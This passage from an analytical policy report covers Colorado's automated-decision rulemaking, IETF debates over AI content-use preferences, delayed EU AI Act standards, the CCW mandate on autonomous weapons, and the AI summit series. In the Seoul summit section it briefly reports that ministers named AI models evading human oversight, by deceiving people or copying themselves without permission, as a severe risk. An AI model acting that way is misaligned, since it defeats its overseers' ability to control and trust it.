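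Other consumer groups later commented on the draft rules. In October 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay jointly told the Attorney General's office that the drafts were a positive step, but that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility.

### What the Attorney General still had to decide

Under the 2024 law, the Attorney General could write rules but did not have to. SB 26-189 requires him to write rules on what a deployer must disclose after an adverse decision and how the rights to correction and human review work. He may also write rules on the rest of the Act, including what "materially influence" means. The group therefore replaced one contested scope test with another and left its definition to him.

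Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser published draft rules on 11 August 2026, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. Weiser had apparently not published final rules by early December, less than a month before the deadline.

Commenters again argued over scope. Under the October draft, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. If a loan officer reads a low score from a credit model, studies the applicant's file and refuses the loan, the score is presumed to have influenced the refusal. The lender can rebut this, for example with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

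Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer would trigger it whenever they reached the same answer as an accurate tool. The objection has some force, but without a presumption an applicant would have to prove what the loan officer was thinking. The Chamber also opposed a requirement to name each source of personal data, whereas the statute refers to "types, categories, and sources".

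Business groups also wanted more time, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber replied that such a statement isn't binding. It may not outlast Weiser's term, which ends days after the deadline for the rules.

The Act also faces a federal challenge. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement in which it criticised Colorado's original law and said the replacement "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FTC argues that the liability terms pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, which could itself be deceptive. Federal law might then override the state's. The FTC took comments until 31 July. A proposed policy statement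 does not strike down a state law, but it gives companies an argument to use in court.

### Why the working group agreed

The task force and the working group differed in privacy, membership, timing and task, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause of their different outcomes. The dates do make some explanations less likely.

One possible factor is the lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against the 2024 law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) dates the suit to April 2026, after the group had voted, so it may have hurried the legislature rather than the group. The US Justice Department joined the suit in late April, and on 27 April Weiser agreed to temporarily not enforce the old law, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The bill appeared four days later. Weiser's agreement might have reduced the urgency, but Arnold & Porter note that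 it rested on the expectation that a new law would replace the old one.

The June 2026 deadline is also a weak explanation by itself. Negotiators in 2025 faced a February 2026 deadline, and legislators moved it. They could have moved the June deadline too. The second deadline may have worked better because everyone had already seen two legislative attempts fail, but no public account confirms this.

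Privacy probably helped the working group agree. The hardest issues were linked, so a negotiator might, for example, offer to drop the duty of care in exchange for stronger disclosure. That kind of offer is risky in a public meeting because supporters may see the concession before they see what the negotiator got in return. The task force also spent most of its meetings listening to presentations, whereas the working group had five months and met more often as the 2026 session began. But privacy also keeps outsiders from seeing who offered what, so they can't tell how much it mattered compared with the extra time.

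Polis also chose the members, and may have chosen people who were ready to compromise. But the Chamber of Commerce and the Technology Association were in both groups. Their change of position is easy to explain, because the new terms suited them better. A consumer advocate who served on the task force and then voted for the framework would be more informative, because the new terms moved away from what advocates had asked for.

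Those concessions are the most visible difference between the two outcomes. The working group never found a version of the duty of care that both sides liked, so it removed the duty. It also accepted a vague limit on human review and left much of the scope question to the Attorney General. The task force might have agreed too if it had been willing to do the same.

Consumer groups accepted less in March 2026 than they had asked for in December 2024, most plausibly because of federal pressure. In December 2025, midway through the talks, President Trump issued an executive order criticizing state laws on algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 law would still take effect if the talks failed, but consumer groups could no longer be confident that it would survive. They may then have preferred a weaker law that was more likely to last, although the FTC's statement in July suggests that the weaker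 law was not much safer.

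## Why have standards bodies stalled on AI?

Colorado's negotiators could finish partly because they left a disputed definition to the Attorney General. Standards committees can rarely do the same, since definitions and tests are most of what they produce. Two of them have run more than a year late on AI. At the IETF, a group working on signals for web publishers has come close to agreement on AI training and web search, but not on other ways AI systems use content. In Europe, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC fell so far behind on standards for the AI Act that the EU postponed the duties those standards were meant to support. Both committees have written plenty of text, so they have narrowed and deferred their work more than stalled completely.

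### A signal for publishers

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. A publisher can use it to exclude a particular crawler, but has no standard way to allow one use of a page and refuse another. For example, a newspaper might want to appear in search results without letting anyone train a chatbot on its articles.

The IETF chartered its AI Preferences group in January 2025 to solve this problem. The group planned one document defining the uses a publisher could allow or refuse, and another on how to attach those preferences to content. Both were due by the end of August 2025, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. In July the group still aimed to submit them on time, as minutes from the IETF (2025) show. It then changed the list of uses three times in just over a year:

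| Version | Uses a publisher could allow or refuse |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing (which included all the others), AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| Late August 2025 | The same list without AI use |
| October 2025 (proposal) | Foundation model production, AI output, search |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search |

### The dispute over "AI use"

"AI use" meant giving content to an already-trained model. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a new local tax, and the chatbot finds a newspaper's article and summarises it. The newspaper may lose a visitor even though nobody trained a model on the article. Many publishers wanted to be able to refuse this kind of use.

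Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) is a participant's account of the dispute. The policy organisation has a stake in the result, because the vocabulary grew out of its proposal and Paul Keller, who works there, co-edits the draft. At a two-day meeting in London in July 2025, objectors argued that the category was far too broad. It would have covered both a tool that describes a page to a blind reader and a chatbot that competes with the page. They also feared that publishers would gain control over uses that copyright law had never let them restrict. Supporters answered that these uses would be central to publishers' future business, and that some existing preference systems already covered them.

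Open Future found the two positions irreconcilable, but the chairs thought there was enough consensus to continue, and the editors kept the category. The argument then moved to the mailing list, where some participants wanted to cover only training. The chairs pointed out that the group's charter explicitly included the use of AI models.

On 8 August 2025 the chairs wrote that they found it "difficult to see a path to consensus in the foreseeable future" and told the editors to remove the category so that the group could finish the rest. The group could still restore the category later.

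Open Future thought the removal made sense but warned that a vocabulary without the category would largely match what AI developers wanted. Many rightsholders believed that "the damage has already been done" in training, and saw more leverage in controlling how AI systems used their work afterwards.

### Why a voluntary signal worried its opponents

The vocabulary does not require anyone to follow a preference, but opponents expected legislators to add that requirement later. They cited the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to following robots.txt.

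They worry that engineers, rather than legislators, could end up defining what the law restricts. Suppose the IETF defines "AI use" for a voluntary signal, and a newspaper sets the signal to "disallow". If a legislature then requires companies and institutions by law to respect any preference expressed in the standard format, the newspaper's setting will determine whether a library may run an AI tool on its articles.

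Open Future replied that critics had overstated the code's reach. The relevant measure covers only the training of general-purpose models, so it would give no legal weight to a preference about AI use. This answers the point about the code but not the worry about future laws. The editors intend the vocabulary for places where preferences create legal obligations and places where they don't. In June 2026, Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still warning that the signals "could potentially become legally binding in some jurisdictions". Noble's article, republished by Techdirt as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), also argued that the proposals threatened archiving, research and accessibility tools.

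In 2025 the editors had tried to reassure opponents by listing reasons that could justify ignoring a preference, such as education, preservation and accessibility. Open Future saw no noticeable drop in opposition. The group discussed the list again in April 2026, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026). One participant wanted to keep a list of reasons because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise obey every signal. Another objected that writing exceptions amounted to setting policy, which was outside the charter. A separate proposal would have given a website's terms of use legal precedence over its signals. Critics answered that the IETF has no authority to rank legal instruments.

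These arguments are about enforcing the text, although it contains no enforcement provisions. They fit Fearon's view that parties bargain harder over terms they expect someone to enforce.

### The failed last call

With "AI use" gone, the chairs issued a last call in September 2025, asking for final objections before sending the document up for approval. They had reported in June that the work was nearly complete, but several participants now challenged the whole approach, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The most important objection was that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, refusing AI is like refusing a programming language, and publishers should instead state which purposes they object to. The IETF moved both deadlines to August 2026.

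By the time participants met in Zürich, they had disputed every remaining category to some degree. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* describes how, over three days, they tried defining the categories by what a system shows its users. "AI output" would cover anything an AI system presented to users, while "search" would cover only results with a link and verbatim excerpts.

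A search company's representative confirmed that ordinary search relies heavily on models trained on the pages in its index. A publisher that allowed search but refused training might therefore disappear from search results. To prevent this, the participants made permission for search include any training that search needed. They could not agree on the word "search", so they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

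The new approach didn't last either. By March 2026 "AI output" had drawn criticism, and the chairs had removed many of the contentious terms from the draft. They were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Co-chair Mark Nottingham said the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them.

At the three-day meeting in April, the less controversial terms still needed a lot of work. Participants dropped "large" from the description of AI models because they saw no practical way to set a size threshold. They debated whether training a spam filter should count as AI training. They realised that limiting search to "verbatim" excerpts could stop a search engine from translating an excerpt or reading it aloud. In a poll of the room, 75% favoured removing "verbatim".

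Polls are an odd tool for a body that rejects voting, and the results still had to be confirmed on the mailing list. Some were later reversed. Participants at the April meeting strongly preferred a broad definition of training that covered AI models in general, and they agreed not to mention model parameters. But the August definition mentions parameters and covers only models used to generate synthetic content.

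### What the August 2026 draft leaves out

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two categories of use, AI model training and search. A publisher can allow or disallow each one, or state no preference. If two statements about the same content conflict, the restriction applies. If nobody has stated a preference, the draft does not say whether the use should go ahead. This is a large omission, because many websites will probably never state one.

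The search category covers links, excerpts and any model training done exclusively for search, but not summaries. The chatbot's summary of the newspaper's tax article therefore falls under neither category, and the newspaper has no standard way to refuse such use. In 2025 Open Future expected publishers in this position to disallow all automated processing and then make an exception for search. The August draft no longer has a category for all automated processing, so publishers can't do this.

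According to a notice at the front, the contents do not reflect the group's consensus "either in whole or part". The group was somewhat closer to agreement than this suggests. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that it met again at the end of August and updated both definitions. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, wrote in early November that participants had provisionally settled most of the definition of search and were still discussing some wording on training. They also still disagreed sharply about the broader category of AI use, sixteen months after the London meeting.

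### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a different signal, a single robots.txt entry that would let a publisher refuse AI training by every participating company. Publishers currently have to list each company's crawler separately. Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, proposed the entry in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* but submitted it as an individual, so it has "no formal standing" at the IETF. The AI Preferences group had not considered it when Cooper wrote on 4 November. Cooper points out that the four companies' support could make it the usual signal whatever the group decides.

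The companies made different promises about timing. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already introducing support in November and that Google planned to follow in 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* described a "voluntary effort" that the company aimed to implement within months. Meta had made no commitment.

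Some publishers' representatives objected to both the process and the content. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, told reporters that supporting a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of how standards should work. Springer also reads the proposal as permitting training unless a publisher opts out, which would set the default in the companies' favour. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with publishers, noted that the four had not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers.

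Kelley's proposal uses the group's definition of training but has no equivalent for search or AI use. Cooper found it notable that search was missing, since Google and Microsoft hold nearly all of the web search market and could have made "search yes, training no" a simple choice.

Publishers have gained some control outside the IETF over how AI products use their content. Microsoft lets them refuse "grounding", the retrieval of content to support an AI answer, but warns that refusing may make them less visible in AI products. By June 2026 the UK's competition regulator had imposed a binding requirement on Google, which began testing an opt-out for its AI search features, as PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports. The regulator could order one company to act, whereas the IETF's chairs had to find wording that publishers, search companies and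 digital rights groups would all accept.

### Europe's missing standards

The European committee, JTC 21, had a harder assignment because a law would depend on its standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These were to be harmonised standards, meaning that companies following them would be presumed to comply with the law, so each definition or test would affect companies' costs.

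The first deadline, April 2025, was ambitious because the Commission made its request before legislators had agreed on the Act, which entered into force only in August 2024. The target moved to August 2025 and then into 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. They gave six late drafts to a small group of experts already involved in the work, who would finish them before returning them to the wider committee. They also allowed drafts that passed a public consultation and vote to be published straight away, without the usual second vote. They now aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Also that October, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public consultation.

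The objections to the drafting group are fairly strong. Experts who receive a nearly finished text under time pressure have less influence than those who write it, and dropping the second vote removes a chance to stop a bad standard. However, the full committee had already missed its deadlines, and the national bodies kept one vote.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, had already criticised the committee. In early 2025 it found that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It also objected to the secrecy of the drafting. Technical committees need people who build the systems, so a large industry presence doesn't prove that industry controls the outcome. But outsiders who can't see the drafts or discussions have little way to check whether it does.

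In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were late. The EU deferred the duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. This spared companies from having to comply without knowing what the standards would require. It also left job applicants and others without the Act's protections for longer, and meant that further delay by the standards committee would harm industry less.

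### Technical difficulty, time and conflicting interests

Technical difficulty slowed the IETF group. Ordinary search depends on trained models, and a careless definition of an excerpt would have restricted translation. Participants found wording for these problems once they understood them. "AI use" was also hard to define, and participants tried narrower versions. One covered only output shown to users, and another would have separated automatic retrieval from files that users supply themselves. If breadth had been the only objection, one of these should have had a better chance, but they had other faults. For example, a user could get around a website's controls by pasting its address into a chatbot.

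A lack of time does not explain the IETF dispute well, since an extra year did not settle it. It better explains the trouble at JTC 21, which had to cover ten subjects and began before the law was final. More time may be enough for a committee that knows roughly what it has to write.

The best statistical evidence on conflicting interests comes from the IETF's history. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied why the organisation became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a commercial business. He compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes only for information, which go through similar procedures but give companies much less to gain or lose. If overwork or more complicated technology fully explained the delay, both kinds of document should have slowed down about equally.

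Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how many worked for companies rather than for universities or other organizations. More commercial participation was associated with longer delays for standards, but not for the informational documents. He concluded that disputes over who would benefit could account for the slowdown. An email address is a rough measure of commercial interest, and companies may send more people to work on standards that are difficult anyway. Comparing standards with the informational documents reduces that second problem but doesn't remove it. His data also predate AI and mostly concern rules for making products work together.

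The AI Preferences dispute fits Simcoe's finding reasonably well. Participants made progress on training and search but did not settle the use that publishers most wanted to control and that AI companies increasingly rely on. But money explains only some of the opposition. Digital rights advocates objected to "AI use" because they wanted to protect readers and researchers, and a payment from AI companies to publishers would not have addressed that concern.

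For JTC 21 the evidence is thinner because so much of the drafting is closed. The quality management draft went to public consultation first. Standards bodies have decades of experience with that subject, but companies also have less to fear from a rule about orderly procedures than from a numerical limit on bias. The order of the drafts could therefore reflect either technical difficulty or conflicting interests. Records of which clauses delayed each draft, and who objected to them, would help to distinguish the two.

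## What does a consensus rule do to a treaty text?

A chair at the IETF can decide that the group has dealt with an objection and move on, but a chair in UN disarmament talks that work by full consensus cannot. In November 2026, that limit helped the United States and Russia turn a plan for treaty negotiations into something much vaguer.

The talks concern autonomous weapons, which Jurist, a legal news service, describes as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. By the middle of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But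 the CCW's 128 parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and put off deciding its legal status.

### Seven years from principles to a draft

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. If an army launches a drone that searches an area for an hour and attacks whatever its software identifies as a tank, a human is responsible for the attack under these principles. But the principles don't specify how large the area may be, how long the drone may search, or whether it may attack people instead of tanks.

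The parties made slow progress on those details. A 2019 proposal would have continued the talks for two years to "work towards developing a framework". Human Rights Watch (2019) called this "weak and unambitious" and warned that states wanting a treaty would pursue one elsewhere. In December 2021 Switzerland, speaking for 16 states, said the end of that year's expert talks had "disappointed us deeply" (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021). Human Rights Watch (2022) attributed the lack of progress to the consensus rule, but also to the absence of deadlines, threats to inclusivity and the lack of a common purpose.

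In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts a more concrete task: to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and 76 did a year later, including 70 of the CCW's parties.

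In September 2026, the experts adopted a final report that defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. The Dutch chair called it a milestone. Campaigners complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it during the week, and that it did not properly address weapons designed to strike people. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes a similar criticism but still treats the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

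So the parties agreed on a definition, often one of the hardest parts of an AI rule, even under the consensus rule. But the report was not binding, and when other states proposed basing a treaty on it two months later, the United States and Russia resisted much harder. This is roughly what Fearon's bargaining argument predicts, although the two governments had also objected to some of the report's content.

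### How the mandate weakened

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, led the work on the next mandate. In October he proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries wanted to go faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

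On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution did not say that the instrument should be binding.

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Most states initially backed Schialer's proposal. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that the parties have not agreed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the later versions:

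| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then a part-binding instrument that the parties would presume to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
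| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last sessions were closed, so the order of the intermediate versions depends largely on the account of Løvold, who favours a treaty. Other reports confirm the outcome.

The most important loss was the word "protocol". A CCW protocol is a treaty that binds the states that accept it, whereas an "instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, but it would still have been a protocol. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" also matters, because the instrument could now just restate existing law. An earlier version had already moved in this direction by saying that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" current rules and add new ones only "where necessary".

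Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" probably matters less. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. Unlike the CCW mandate, however, the cybercrime mandate named a convention as the goal.

The treaty's supporters made these concessions in an order that hurt them. They gave up the word "protocol" overnight to win over the United States and Russia. At 2:00 Russia was reportedly still objecting to "negotiate", which had been in Schialer's proposal from the start. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. That may have been a real limit or, as often in two-level games, a bargaining tactic. If it was real, no concession on legal status could have kept "negotiate" in the text.

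### Two objections and one defence

The United States objected because it preferred voluntary, non-binding norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Jurist reports that Russia also cited a 2024 working paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. According to Løvold, both governments had earlier asked for open-ended "discussions" and for "guidelines" instead of a protocol.

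Russia's argument has some basis, since the 2019 principles confirm that existing law applies. Most other governments replied that states had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. For instance, an army must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no treaty specifies what a commander must know about a drone's software before letting it make that distinction.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry defended the result as a significant step forward. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry said the agreement showed that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. It acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, that the consensus rule had made this impossible for now, and that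 the main work lay ahead.

The new mandate is an advance on the 2023 one, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument". The new one is to write the instrument itself, in 2027 and 2028, with all the main military powers taking part. But it is a clear retreat from Schialer's proposal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had said in August that the experts' draft was a strong enough basis for a treaty, and it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called the result "an empty agreement". That seems too harsh, since the mandate has a two-year schedule. But the parties will have to decide the instrument's legal status by consensus too, so the United States or Russia can block a protocol again in 2028.

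### A binding treaty with wide exceptions

The United States also influenced the Council of Europe's AI convention, which came out of a different process. A committee of governments, chaired by Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, wrote it between 2022 and March 2024. The member states negotiated with the EU and with non-member countries such as the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, and kept civil society observers out of the drafting group.

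The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention in May 2024. They usually seek consensus but can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. As a non-member, the United States had no vote, but it had influence because many other governments wanted it to sign.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. Early drafts did cover them, as the EU wanted, but the United States wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector. Under the compromise, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose other measures for the rest of the private sector.

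States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. A government could therefore choose not to apply the convention to an intelligence agency's face recognition system. The convention does not cover national defence at all, so an army's autonomous drones are outside its scope.

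The United States signed the convention in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature, and was one of 21 signatories by mid-June 2026. The convention enters into force about three months after it has enough ratifications, and it then binds only the states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. US ratification looks unlikely, so the Europeans may have accepted a weaker rule on companies for the sake of US membership without getting the United States as a party.

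The drafters kept the European convention legally binding but narrowed what it must cover. In Geneva, the parties kept the subject without settling what the text would say or whether it would be binding. A government without a veto could weaken the European text because others wanted its signature. Under a consensus rule, a government can weaken a text even when the others are willing to go ahead without it.

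### How much of the blame belongs to the rule?

The consensus rule is easy to criticise. Most states backed Schialer's proposal, and a majority vote would probably have passed it. Instead, nearly every known wording change moved the mandate towards what the two main objectors wanted. The CCW's parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 supports this view. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. Only the decision rule had changed. However, the negotiators had written the text to win consensus, so the adopted treaty still contained the compromises they had made for that purpose.

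Other evidence suggests that the consensus rule is only part of the explanation. In 1995, under the same consensus practice, the CCW's parties agreed to a binding and specific ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet used such weapons widely, so few governments had much to lose. Governments have far more to lose from limits on autonomous weapons, which several armies are developing and some already use.

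The consensus rule has also blocked weak texts. In 2011 the United States and other large holders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted the weapons without banning them. About 50 states refused, mainly because they had already written a treaty outside the CCW that did ban them. Their objection blocked the protocol, which would have competed with the ban as a weaker standard.

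The CCW's parties can also get around part of the rule. Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128 parties), the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The 70 parties that had called the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiations would be enough.

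Some of them might not sign such a request, because many had asked for talks that included every party. Article 8 may also leave the veto in place at the end of negotiations. New protocols must be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would probably argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. Still, treaty supporters could at least have tried to open formal negotiations without Russia's permission, and so far they have chosen not to.

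The most likely reason is that they want the military powers inside the treaty. Support is also lower among the most vocal states. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

The consensus rule explains the mandate's weak wording better than it explains the lack of a treaty binding the United States and Russia. A majority could have adopted stronger wording, but it could not have made either government ratify the resulting treaty.

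### Landmines and cluster munitions

Twice before, states that wanted a firm ban have negotiated one outside the CCW, and the largest military powers did not join. The first ban was on landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty within about a year. The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and did not sign after failing to get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

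The cluster munitions treaty followed a similar course. In 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate new rules on the weapons, so Norway started talks outside the CCW. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban.

| | Landmine treaty (1997) | Cluster munitions treaty (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines | The same for cluster munitions |
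| Deadline to destroy stockpiles | 4 years | 8 years |
| Deadline to clear contaminated land | 10 years | 10 years |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China | United States, Russia, China |

Both treaties let states request more time to clear land, and the cluster munitions treaty also lets them request more time to destroy stockpiles. Its negotiators also compromised by leaving out of the definition some weapons that carry fewer than ten small bombs and meet limits on weight and targeting. They also let members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which made it easier for NATO members to join. Both treaties still specify who must do what and by when, which the CCW's new mandate does not.

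### Should supporters leave the CCW again?

Treaty supporters have reasons to negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They already have a draft that 76 states consider good enough to negotiate from, and Canada's process for the landmine treaty took only 14 months from the first invitation to signature. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for more than ten years, while separate summits on military AI have produced only non-binding declarations.

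A treaty can also change the behaviour of non-members. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States, which had not joined, almost entirely avoided using anti-personnel mines for many years. A ban on autonomous weapons might discourage companies from building them if enough of their customers were members.

One objection is that a treaty without the United States and Russia would not cover two of the armies whose weapons matter most. Landmines were cheap, old and easy to recognise, but a weapon's autonomy can depend on its software. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval before each attack or attack without it, and an update could switch it from one to the other. An inspector might not be able to tell from the drone how an army had used it the day before. Members that obeyed the ban could therefore worry about other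 members cheating as well as about rivals that had never joined.

Recent experience with the landmine treaty makes this concern more serious. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it since late 2025 because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. The United States, also outside the treaty, agreed in 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, because armies already consider these weapons useful.

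An outside process might also give the United States and Russia a reason to abandon the CCW talks. That matters only if the talks could produce limits that either would accept, and nothing either government did in November suggests this is likely. But if neither country joined a ban, even voluntary guidelines that both followed might protect more civilians.

Supporters could take part in the CCW talks in 2027 and 2028 while preparing a separate conference in case the talks fail. A credible threat to go ahead alone could also improve their position inside the CCW, but they have weakened that threat by not acting on it. Human Rights Watch warned in 2019 that willing states would go elsewhere, and seven years later no group of them had opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW. A government would probably have to announce a date, as Canada did in 1996, to make the threat believable.

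## What have international AI summits and dialogues produced beyond declarations?

The summits' more durable results are government testing institutes and a shared scientific report. Most hosts have preferred vague declarations, even though no government can veto a summit text as Russia could veto wording in Geneva. A host could publish something specific and accept fewer signatures. The clearest promise of operational detail, on thresholds for severe AI risk, lapsed within a year.

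### The Seoul promise

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on two dangers to watch for. An AI model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in acquiring chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

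The ministers did not say how much assistance from a model would be too much. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task using the internet alone, and 15% can with a model's help. A threshold would determine whether that increase is severe enough to require action. The ministers planned to identify such thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

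That wording commits the signatories to little, but Britain, which co-hosted the summit, described it in firmer terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* says countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

The work that followed included *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), for which 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society rated 98 statements in autumn 2024. Most agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, that outsiders should be able to verify them and governments to enforce them, and that companies should report when they cross one. The experts were divided on how to set any particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what role to give training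 compute, the computing power used to build a model. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for risk, and developers can game limits based on it.

This is the familiar pattern of agreement on principle and disagreement on detail. Fearon's bargaining argument explains little of it, because the experts were answering a questionnaire with no deal at stake. A simpler explanation is that nobody yet knew enough, since the experts generally agreed that reliable ways to estimate these risks were lacking. The survey may have made thresholds look more popular than they were, because it never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

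On 7 February 2025, just before leaders met in Paris, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought experts together to discuss thresholds. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists the Seoul promise among the initiatives behind the event. People from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI developers, researchers and EU officials. The US aviation regulator limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set a comparable number for AI, because there were few past incidents to learn from and the same model could serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

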